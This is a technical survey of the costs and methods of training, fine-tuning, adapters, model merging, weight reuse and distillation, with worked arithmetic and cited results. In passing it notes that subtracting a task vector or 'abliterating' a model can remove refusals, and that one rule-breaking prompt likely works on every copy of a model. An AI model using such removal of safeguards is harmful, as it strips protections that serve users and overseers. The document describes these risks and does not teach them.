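The final training run is usually a small part of what a developer spends on computing for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. According to Epoch AI, the estimate covers models that OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs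 went on one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

The rest of the R&D computing went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. It also included failed runs, but companies rarely disclose enough to count those separately. A company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't.

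Epoch AI also breaks down total spending at three companies, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for R&D | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | counted under staff | 86 | 48 |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections and are less reliable than the other two companies' accounts. Staff cost far less than R&D computing at both Chinese companies. In a 2024 study of earlier models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI found that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs and energy for 2% to 6%.

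Good estimates of what a single training run costs in 2026 are scarce, although total spending on computing has grown sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Both figures include the cost of serving users, so they don't show how much it costs to train a model.

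GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> operations of pretraining if OpenAI had kept to its earlier growth trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* By the training rule, a run of that size would cost roughly $2.2 billion at 35% utilisation and October's H100 price. A company with its own chips or a long-term contract might pay much less.

### How often developers start again

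Developers probably build most releases on an existing base model, though they rarely disclose this. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in early 2025 would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The leading developers released new models every few months that year, and starting afresh for each one would be extremely expensive. Short gaps don't prove that two releases share a base, however, because a developer can pretrain the next base while it improves the current one.

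As with Grok 4.7, a model's name is a poor guide to how much training it took. Despite its new number, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's decision to do more post-training, the training that follows pretraining, on a smaller model.

Reusing a base model once saved almost all the compute needed to train a new model. Until late 2024, pretraining took about 100 times as much compute as post-training for most language models. Developers then found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that this let them reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, so they expanded post-training rapidly, by one estimate tenfold every four months. If post-training took as much compute as pretraining, reusing a base model would save only half the total.

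### Cheaper ways to teach an old model

A small lesson uses far less training data (D) than pretraining, so the training rule gives a very low price. The table uses the same 70-billion-weight model, with H100s at 35% utilisation and $2.74 an hour.

| Method | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | 2 trillion | 674,000 | $1.8 million |
| Continuing pretraining on a new subject | 50 billion | 16,900 | $46,000 |
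| Full fine-tuning | 100 million | 34 | $92 |
| Training an adapter | 100 million | 22 | $62 |
| Putting the lesson in the context | None | None | Nothing in advance |

Training an adapter instead of the full model reduces the arithmetic by only about a third. Adapter training still has to run the whole model forwards and send the error back through every layer, which takes four operations per weight and token. Full training takes two more to calculate how to change the original weights, which stay fixed when training an adapter.

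The larger saving is in memory. Full fine-tuning commonly needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight itself, its latest correction and a record of earlier ones. For this model, that comes to 1.1 terabytes, which requires at least 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Training an adapter needs this extra storage only for the adapter's own few weights. The original model takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so two or three chips may be enough.

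The figures in the table are close to the lowest possible costs. Small jobs use chips less efficiently than long runs, and the first attempt may fail. Replay also increases D. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to write many answers before it can learn from them, and generating text leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Somebody also has to collect and check the new examples, and a day of an engineer's time would probably cost more than the $92 of computing.

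### When an update pays for itself

Suppose an update costs F dollars, and that without it every request would need L extra tokens of context at a price of p per token. If both methods work equally well, the update has paid for itself after this many requests:

N = F / (pL)

At $0.30 per million tokens, a 20,000-token instruction document adds $0.006 to the cost of each request. If F is $600, enough for six attempts at the $92 fine-tuning run with a little left over, the update pays for itself after 100,000 requests.

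Leading models have cost much more than $0.30. Grok 4 launched in 2025 at $3.00 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million cached ones, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Caching means the provider saves its calculations for a passage that many requests share instead of repeating them. OpenAI charged $5.00 per million input tokens for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

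| Price per million tokens | Extra cost per request | Requests needed to recover $600 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.30, the example above | $0.006 | 100,000 |
| $0.75, Grok 4 with caching | $0.015 | 40,000 |
| $3.00, Grok 4 without caching | $0.06 | 10,000 |
| $5.00, GPT-5.5 without caching | $0.10 | 6,000 |

Customers usually can't fine-tune these models for the price of renting chips, so the last three rows show only how the result depends on p. Caching matters a lot because providers can cache a fixed set of instructions.

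Counting operations instead of dollars removes the provider's prices from the comparison. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes 6PD operations. Reading L extra tokens of context takes 2PL operations per request, because it involves only a forward pass. The totals are equal after 3D/L requests, regardless of the model's size. With 100 million training tokens and 20,000 tokens of context, that is 15,000 requests without caching.

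The lesson also has to stay useful long enough to recover the cost of the update. If a company revises its instructions every month, it has to pay for a new update each time, and in the $0.30 example it would need over 3,300 requests a day to save money. Continuous training makes F an ongoing cost. If the training chip in Fallah and colleagues' prototype were an H100, it would cost $66 a day, as much as the extra context for about 11,000 requests.

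Falling prices favour the context further. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate by Roodman and Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years. At a constant $0.30 per million tokens, an operator making 40,000 requests a quarter would recover the $600 cost of the update in two and a half quarters. If the price fell by 47% each quarter, the extra context would cost $240 in the first quarter, $127 in the second and $67 in the third. The total would never exceed about $510, so the update would never pay for itself.

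This calculation assumes that the operator keeps switching to cheaper models. The operator can use a document in the context with a new model the same day, but an adapter works only with the base model it was made for, so the operator would have to train a new adapter. An operator that has to stay with one model at a fixed price would benefit less from waiting.

### Why separate weights for every user are expensive

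Giving each user a separate copy of a large model would cost far more than training it. Each copy of the 70-billion-weight model needs 140 gigabytes, so copies for 1,000 users would need 140 terabytes. Renting two H100s to keep one copy ready costs about $132 a day, even when it is idle. If the copy saved $0.006 per request, its user would have to send about 22,000 requests a day to cover that rent, although they would no longer have to pay for a shared service.

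Separate copies also prevent batching, in which a server handles many users' requests together. To write one token for a single user, two H100s take about 21 milliseconds to read 140 gigabytes of weights from memory and only about 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. If many users share the same weights, the chips can read each weight once and use it for everyone's next token. In principle, about 300 users could share each reading before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. The practical number is smaller, partly because each conversation needs its own memory.

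Adapters restore most of this sharing. An adapter with 200 million weights takes up 0.4 gigabytes, so 1,000 of them need 400 gigabytes instead of 140,000. The server runs everyone's requests through the same base model in one batch, then adds the small correction from each user's adapter. It can keep idle adapters in cheaper memory and load them when needed. S-LoRA, a system that Sheng and colleagues published in 2023, served thousands of adapters from a single chip this way.

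Applying the corrections still takes some time, especially if every request in a batch uses a different adapter. If this adds s dollars to the cost of each request, the break-even point becomes F / (pL − s), and the update never pays for itself if s is at least pL. Notes in the context need no separate weights, so they are probably the cheapest way to store a few facts about each of a million users.

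### Can testing cost more than training?

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, argue that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is that it loses its certification. A released model has test results, security reviews and outside approvals that apply only to its exact weights. A fine-tuning run that costs $92 produces different weights, so the developer has to repeat the tests and reviews and get the approvals again.

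Their solution relies on rounding. Developers often shrink a model by storing each weight in four bits, which allow only 16 values (plus a scale shared by a group of weights). Many slightly different numbers therefore round to the same stored value. If everything between 0.45 and 0.55 is stored as 0.50, a weight of 0.50 can change to 0.53 and still round to 0.50. Liu and colleagues train each weight only within the range that rounds to its stored value, and keep the changes in a separate file. Rounding the updated weights reproduces the released file exactly, and removing the changes restores the original model. Several models trained this way learned 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts.

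However, the updated model still behaves differently from the certified one, and Liu and colleagues concede that the old test results don't apply to it. Over a full cycle of updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by 13.7 points. The method makes it easy to return to the certified version, but so does an ordinary adapter if the developer keeps it separate from the base model. The method's main advantage over an adapter seems to be that the model forgets less.

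The intervals also fill up. In one set of experiments, the model's total capacity for new lessons was only about 2.3 to 3.4 times what it learned from the first task. The developer can make more room by rounding the weights again, but the new file needs its own certification.

Their broader claim about costs is right for many small updates. Suppose two specialists spend a week testing the model at $100 an hour each. Testing then costs T = $8,000, and the break-even point is:

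N = (F + T) / (pL) = ($600 + $8,000) / $0.006 ≈ 1.4 million requests

Without the testing, the figure was 100,000. A medical product that needs outside approval could cost far more to test than this, and a delay also has drawbacks if users are waiting for a correction.

The claim that testing by people costs more than computing is wrong for new frontier models. Anthropic's R&D computing in 2025 cost an estimated $4.1 billion, while staff and all its other costs apart from serving users came to $2.9 billion, so testing by people couldn't have cost more than the computing even if every employee had done nothing else. The claim also doesn't fit Cursor's five-hour loop very well, because the testing there is automated.

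Adding a 20,000-token document to a model's context can change the model's behaviour as much as a small update can, so a careful operator would test the document too. But reviewers can read the document and correct a bad line without retraining anything.

Developers can also reduce the cost of testing by putting several lessons into one release. If ten lessons share the $8,000 test, each has to recover only $800 of it. However, users wait longer for the first lesson, and if the new version fails a test, the developer has to find out which of the ten caused the problem.

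## Reusing weights: copies, adapters and merged models

Developers can also share what a model has learned by reusing its weights, so the recipient needs no training. Copying a whole checkpoint transfers everything the model has learned. An adapter transfers what was learned in one round of fine-tuning, and merging combines what several models have learned, but both normally require models that come from the same base model.

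### Exact copies

Every instance that loads the same checkpoint file has the same abilities, including any the developer hasn't noticed. Copying a model is much faster than training one. The 70-billion-weight model in the cost examples takes up 140 gigabytes, so a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about two minutes.

A copy of a model's weights leaves out any notes the original system stored elsewhere, but it includes the model's faults. A prompt that gets one instance to ignore its rules will probably work on all the others.

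Many people run "quantized" copies of a model, in which the weights are rounded to make the file smaller. These copies usually behave much like the original, but not identically.

Access to a model's weights limits copying more than technology does. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so only they and the cloud companies they work with can start new instances. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model or train it further.

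Copies of a model stay identical until someone trains one of them. Suppose two hospitals download the same model, and one trains it to summarise X-ray reports while the other trains it to prepare insurance claims. If the first hospital replaces its file with the second's, it gains the skill of preparing claims but loses the skill of summarising X-ray reports. To have both, it needs a way to move or combine only the changes made by training.

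### Adapters and the base they belong to

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what is now the most common kind of adapter. A language model consists mostly of large tables of weights. For a table W with d rows and k columns, LoRA leaves W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W′ = W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. When an input x arrives, A reduces its k numbers to r, B expands those to d, and the model adds the result to its usual output:

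h = Wx + BAx

The adapter for this table has r(d + k) weights, and the table itself has dk. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as a typical size for d and k, and uses a rank r of 8. With these values, the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights. The full table has 16,777,216, which is 256 times as many.

Every number in B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like its base. An adapter's small size limits what it can do, because it can respond to only r separate patterns in its input. Hu and colleagues guessed that most tasks need only a simple change, even in a very large table. On GPT-3, whose tables have a full rank of up to 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. They also tested RoBERTa, a small model for understanding text. It averaged 89.0 on eight standard tests with LoRA, which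 trained 0.8 million weights, and 88.9 with full fine-tuning, which trained 355 million. These tasks were short and fairly easy, and Marek and colleagues' experiment with mathematics suggests that an adapter may do worse when there is more to learn.

One of Hu and colleagues' adapters for GPT-3 takes up 35 megabytes, and the full model takes up 350 gigabytes. To switch between adapters, an operator can subtract one adapter's matrix product BA from the weights and add the other's.

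An adapter usually doesn't work on a different base model. If the new model's tables have different dimensions, the operator can't add BA to them. If the dimensions match, the operator can add it, but the effect may be quite different, because each model develops its own way of representing information during training. A pattern that represents JavaScript in one model might represent something unrelated in another. Training a new adapter may be impossible because users often no longer have the original data, according to *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025).

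Moving an adapter between two base models is easier if the models are closely related. *LoRA-X* (2025) describes an adapter designed to move between versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It can only strengthen or weaken features that the base model already has, and those features are similar from one version to the next. A LoRA-X adapter learned a visual style called BlueFire on one version and reproduced it on another without more training, while an ordinary LoRA adapter moved the same way did not. However, a LoRA-X adapter can't teach the model a feature it lacks.

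*Cross-LoRA* (2025) attempts the harder job of converting ordinary adapters between unrelated model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. It finds the main directions in each model's weights, lines up the two sets, and rewrites the adapter to fit the new model, all without training data. But two directions can line up mathematically without representing the same thing, so an operator would still have to test each converted adapter.

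### Adding up what several models learned

A developer can also combine several fine-tuned models into one. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the difference that fine-tuning makes to each weight:

τ<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>

Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the base model's weights and θ<sub>t</sub> is the weights after training on task t. The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of these differences, which *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) writes as:

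θ<sub>merged</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>t</sub> α<sub>t</sub>τ<sub>t</sub>

Each α<sub>t</sub> sets how strongly to apply one task's changes. Developers usually choose these values by testing several. An adapter's BA is also a task vector, stored in compressed form.

The two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting is an example of when this works. Its base weights are (1, 1). Training it on task B, which is to output 3 for the input (1, 0), gives the task vector (+2, 0). If another developer trains a separate copy on task C, which is to output 0 for the input (0, 1), the task vector is (0, −1). Adding both vectors to the base gives (3, 0), which solves both tasks, although neither developer saw the other's data.

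Suppose the second developer had instead trained the copy on task D, which is to output 4 when the input is (1, 1). Training raises both weights equally, so the vector is (+1, +1). Adding both this vector and B's to the original weights gives (4, 2). The output for B is then 4 instead of 3, and the output for D is 6 instead of 4. Applying both vectors at half strength gives (2.5, 1.5), which produces the correct output for D but 2.5 for B. The two vectors interfere because both raise the first weight.

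*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls the helpful condition "weight disentanglement". Roughly, each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on inputs from its own task. B and C meet this condition, but merging them still doesn't prevent forgetting. For task A's input, (1, 1), the base model correctly outputs 2, but the merged model outputs 3.

### From image models to chatbots

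The first merging experiments worked surprisingly well. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that links images with text, on eight tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and satellite photographs. When they added two task vectors, the merged model kept on average 98.9% of the fine-tuned copies' accuracy. The best model made from all eight kept 91.2%. Most of the vectors were nearly perpendicular, like those for B and C, which may be why they interfered so little. The main exceptions were vectors for similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

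Subtracting a task vector can remove a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on the model's general ability to predict text. The same method could presumably remove a behaviour the developer wanted to keep, such as refusing dangerous requests.

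Merging also helps when the models have all learned the same task. Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the versions' weights. Their main method added models to the average one at a time, starting with the most accurate, and kept each only if the averaged model's accuracy on a separate set of images didn't fall.

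The best of 72 versions of CLIP scored 80.38% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while a soup made by averaging the weights of selected versions scored 81.03%. On harder images, such as sketches and unusual photographs, the best single version scored 47.83% and the soup scored 50.75%. Averaging all 72 versions gave 79.97% on ImageNet, slightly worse than the best single version. A soup made from versions of a larger model reached 90.94%, a record at the time. The gains are small, but they require no extra training, and a soup takes no more computation to run than a single model.

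Merging has since worked on much larger language models. In 2024, Yadav, Vu and colleagues at Google merged up to eight specialist models with as many as 64 billion weights each, and found that larger models were easier to merge. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, used merging to build Command A, a commercial model with 111 billion weights that it released in 2025. Cohere trained specialist models in areas such as coding, mathematics and safety from a shared starting point, merged them, and then trained the result further. This let separate teams work in parallel, but they all worked for one company that could plan the merge from the start.

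Merging models from strangers is less reliable. Ilharco and colleagues searched 427 public models for task vectors that would improve their own model on four language tasks. Even with the best one for each task, its average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6. Tests of merging can also be easier than real use. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026), for example, describes experiments with eight public adapters chosen because each greatly improved its base model. These are better adapters than someone downloading at random would get.

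Public models may even be made for opposite purposes. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 12 versions of a small Llama model in its merging experiments. One had been trained for safety, and another had been "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed its refusals. A person who merges such models can't tell from their names which behaviour the merged model will have.

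Merged models don't yet reliably perform as well as the specialized models they combine. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) describes equal performance as an ideal that current ways of combining task vectors fall short of. A company that needs the best possible result on one task is therefore probably better off keeping that task's adapter separate.

### Why unrelated networks can't simply be averaged

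Task vectors work because the fine-tuned models share a starting point. Two networks trained separately can do exactly the same thing with differently arranged weights, so averaging their weights can produce a network that does it badly.

Two tiny networks each have one input, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units use relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A computes relu(x) − relu(−x), which always equals x. For example, it gives 5 − 0 = 5 when x is 5, and 0 − 5 = −5 when x is −5. Network B has the same two hidden units in the opposite order.

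| | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | x |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | x |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When networks A and B are averaged, each pair of corresponding weights cancels out, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If a developer first swaps B's two units, along with the weights attached to them, B becomes identical to A, and averaging them just gives A again.

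An adapter can fail on a new base model for the same reason. For example, if an adapter made for network A adds 1 to the weight out of unit 1, A doubles positive inputs and leaves negative ones unchanged. On network B, the same adapter changes that weight from −1 to 0, so B turns negative inputs into 0 and doesn't double positive ones.

Fine-tuned copies of the same base model mostly avoid this problem because their units start in the same order, and brief training rarely rearranges them. Ilharco and colleagues found that merging worked less well when the copies were fine-tuned with a high learning rate, which moves the weights further.

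### Lining up the units first

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, tried to reorder one network's units to match another's before averaging their weights. They couldn't test every order, because even a simple network with three layers of 512 units has about 10<sup>3,498</sup> possible orders. Their fastest method matches units with similar weights, one layer at a time, and repeats until the match stops improving. It takes seconds and needs no data.

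To measure success, they gradually changed one network's weights into the other's and looked for the worst point on the way:

barrier = max<sub>λ</sub> L((1 − λ)θ<sub>A</sub> + λθ<sub>B</sub>) − ½[L(θ<sub>A</sub>) + L(θ<sub>B</sub>)]

L is the network's error, and λ runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). A barrier of zero means that no mixture has a higher error than the average of the two networks' errors.

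After alignment, the barrier disappeared for networks that recognise handwritten digits. It also disappeared for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but only if the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier by 67%, so averaging still made performance considerably worse. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would help there too.

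The researchers also tested whether aligning and merging two networks could combine what they had learned from different data. Each network was trained on most of the examples from a different half of 100 image categories and only a few from the other half. The merged network had a lower error than either one on a measure that accounts for how confident the answers are, but it wasn't more accurate than both. A network trained on all the data did better than the merged one.

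Aligning more than two networks is harder. The original method matches each network to the average of all the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that before alignment, that average may be a broken network. The paper's alternative merges eight networks in pairs, then merges the four results in pairs, and so on, which takes more computation.

These were image networks, far smaller than a modern chatbot. Two chatbots from different companies usually also differ in their number of layers, the width of those layers and how they split text into tokens, so their units don't match one to one. This matters to an old dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over how easily separate AI projects could share what their systems learn.

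### Joining networks without merging them

Another approach, called stitching, keeps both networks frozen and trains a small layer to translate between them. In the tiny example, joining A's hidden units directly to B's output weights gives −relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals −x. A connecting layer that swaps the two signals makes the output x again. In a real network, the developer doesn't know the right translation, so training has to find it from examples.

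In 2022, DeepMind built Flamingo by joining a frozen image network to a frozen language model with trained connecting layers. The language model could then answer questions about pictures. In 2024, Bansal, Samanta and colleagues at Google connected a large language model to a smaller one trained on languages with little written material. The combined system got better at translating those languages into English, although neither model's weights changed.

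Stitching can therefore combine models that averaging would ruin. But the operator has to run both networks, which takes more memory and computing than running one. The developer also has to train a new connection for each pair and needs access to the internal signals of both models, which rules out most commercial chatbots. If the developer replaces one of the models, the connection will probably stop working, just as an adapter would.

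### How much reuse happens in practice

People reuse open weights on a very large scale. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had over 2 million public models by the end of 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it starts from the other's weights, not just its design or code.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. In 40,922 of these, the parent was itself fine-tuned from another model, so about four in five fine-tuned models came directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent. Some families reach almost 40 generations, but such long chains are unusual.

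The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 members, including 18 made directly from IBM's model. Thirteen of those 18 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned versions. Only two of the fine-tuned versions had descendants of their own. Laufer and colleagues found that merged models were considerably rarer than other kinds, so people usually extend one model instead of combining several.

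The links between parent and child models depend on what uploaders choose to report, and they don't show how much of a parent's ability its descendants kept. Uploaders also tend to report less with each generation, and a parent's documentation is on average about twice as long as its child's. Someone who downloads a model many generations removed from the original may therefore have little idea what its ancestors learned.

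Much of this activity now builds on a few base models. Alibaba's Qwen family had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face in August 2026, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times as many as Meta's Llama had, and people had been adding 180 to 210 a day throughout the year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to a mid-August article in Fortune (2026), perhaps because it counts models on other sites.

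Neither total measures how much new learning people have added. Some derivatives are only conversions to another file format, and many have hardly any users. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the same report, reports 28,531 Qwen conversions to one popular format. It also says that 85.6% of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads.

Hardware affects which models people adapt. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) found that Hugging Face discussions about fine-tuning were concentrated on smaller models, which more people can afford to train. A trillion-weight model may be free to download but require more hardware than most people have.

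### American products on Chinese weights

A company can gain a lot by starting from another's weights, as Cursor did with Composer. Composer 2 and 2.5 both come from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Kimi has about a trillion weights. Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on a large amount of code, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to work with Cursor's own software.

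Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an independent index of coding ability. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65 at their highest settings, and both cost more to use. Cursor therefore came close to the leading developers of the time without training its own base model. The scores don't measure how much Moonshot's work contributed to this result, but starting from Kimi saved Cursor a very expensive stage of training.

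Chinese developers have become the main source of the open models that others fine-tune. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) studied about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, then widened their lead. The Decoder reports that Stanford researchers found 63% of the new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

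Other American companies use these models. A November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees lists Airbnb and DoorDash alongside Cursor, according to The Record. The investor Alex Brunicki told Fortune (2026) in August that many companies were fine-tuning open models on very specific industry data and weren't using the most advanced models for everything.

The House chairs regard this as a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Exact copying does make a hidden flaw in a popular base model harder to contain, since the flaw could reach thousands of products before anyone found it. Moonshot can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, but it also can't secretly change them.

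### What a new base model leaves behind

Much of this work loses its value when a developer trains a new base model from scratch. The new model starts with random weights and develops its own internal representations, so old adapters and task vectors won't work with it, even if it has the same design and a similar name.

Cursor has been training new models from scratch, so it can't simply add the difference between Composer's weights and Kimi's to them. That difference includes whatever Composer learned from users' reactions during live training. Cursor can still use the conversations, reward calculations and tests from that training, but it has to train the new models on them again.

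Retraining one adapter takes little computing, as the cost examples showed, and a company with a thousand customers could probably afford to retrain all their adapters. Having the data to do so is the greater difficulty, because a company that deleted its customers' conversations to protect their privacy may have kept only the adapters, which are useless on the new base model. It could still run the old model with those adapters and train the new one on its answers, which is a form of distillation.

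A better base model may already do what the old adapter was trained to do, so the company should test it without an adapter before paying to make another. The base model is more likely to have learned a general skill, such as writing in a common programming language, than a customer's private rules.

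## Passing on abilities through outputs, data and written instructions

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), as when a company trains a new model on its old model's answers. The two models can have different designs, and the student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights. Abilities can also spread through shared training data, or through written instructions, which an agent can use without further training.

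### Matching a teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described the classic distillation method. For example, a student model learning to recognise objects might see a photograph of a husky. The label gives only the right answer, but a trained teacher model also scores every wrong answer, and those scores show that the photograph looks more like a wolf than a teapot.

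The teacher turns its scores, s<sub>k</sub>, into probabilities:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(s<sub>k</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub>/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. If the scores for husky, wolf and teapot are 8, 4 and 0, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. As *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) points out, such lopsided probabilities can hide useful information. Raising T to 4 changes them to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which makes the resemblance to a wolf much easier to learn. The student then minimises:

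L = αL<sub>label</sub> + (1 − α)T²L<sub>match</sub>, where L<sub>match</sub> = −Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub><sup>teacher</sup> log p<sub>k</sub><sup>student</sup>

L<sub>label</sub> is the student's error against the correct labels, and α sets how much the labels count. L<sub>match</sub> is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at the same temperature. A temperature of T shrinks the training signal from L<sub>match</sub> by a factor of about T², so the equation multiplies L<sub>match</sub> by T². Hinton and colleagues kept the labels because a small student usually can't match its teacher exactly, and it helps if the student's errors lean towards the right answer.

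A language model chooses each token in the same way, so a developer can apply this loss at every position in a text.

### Learning from the text alone

Outsiders can't use this method on most commercial chatbots, because the companies don't reveal the full probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. They can still collect the teacher's answers and train a student to predict them:

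L(θ) = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>)

Here x is the prompt and y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the examples. One answer shows only the tokens the teacher picked, but many answers show how often it makes each choice. If the teacher checks a project's files before installing anything in 90 of 100 examples, the student learns to do so about 90% of the time.

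Distillation works even when two networks arrange their units differently, which can make averaging fail. Networks A and B in the earlier example computed the same thing with their units in opposite orders, so averaging them gave zero. If B had computed something else, a developer could have trained it on pairs of A's inputs and outputs, whatever the order of its units. *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020) lists this as an advantage over other ways of shrinking a network. The two models must choose from the same set of tokens if one is trained to match the other's probabilities directly, but not if it is trained on the other's text.

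The student's developer can also let the student write the answers and have the teacher assess every token, as in the self-distillation experiments by Dong and colleagues. The feedback then addresses mistakes the student makes, and it is far more detailed than in reinforcement learning, which usually gives one reward for a whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a developer's report that this method gave better results than reinforcement learning for about a tenth of the chip time. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, so a company can use it with its own models or open-weight ones, but not with a rival's private model.

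### DeepSeek's small students

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. It also released six smaller models, made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that R1 and some of the smaller models solved at the first attempt, according to DeepSeek's paper.

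| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion weights) | 79.8 | 97.3 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of distillation. It scored 47.0% on AIME, about 26 percentage points below the distilled version. The model therefore learned much more from copying a strong model's reasoning than from its own trial and error, although this required training R1 first. The smallest distilled model did nearly as well as R1 on the easier test but solved far fewer of the hard problems.

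### How much does an imitator gain?

Newer experiments also show large gains, but some are easy to misread. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, rose from 0.76% to between 51.75% and 54.78%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3.43%, so the worked steps mattered. However, Meta's chat version of the same model scores about 78%. Before this training, the model probably already had much of the necessary ability and needed to learn how to lay out a solution.

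On MATH, which is harder, the worked solutions helped much less. The student scored 11.25% after training on questions and answers, and between 12.09% and 16.33% after training on the commercial models' solutions.

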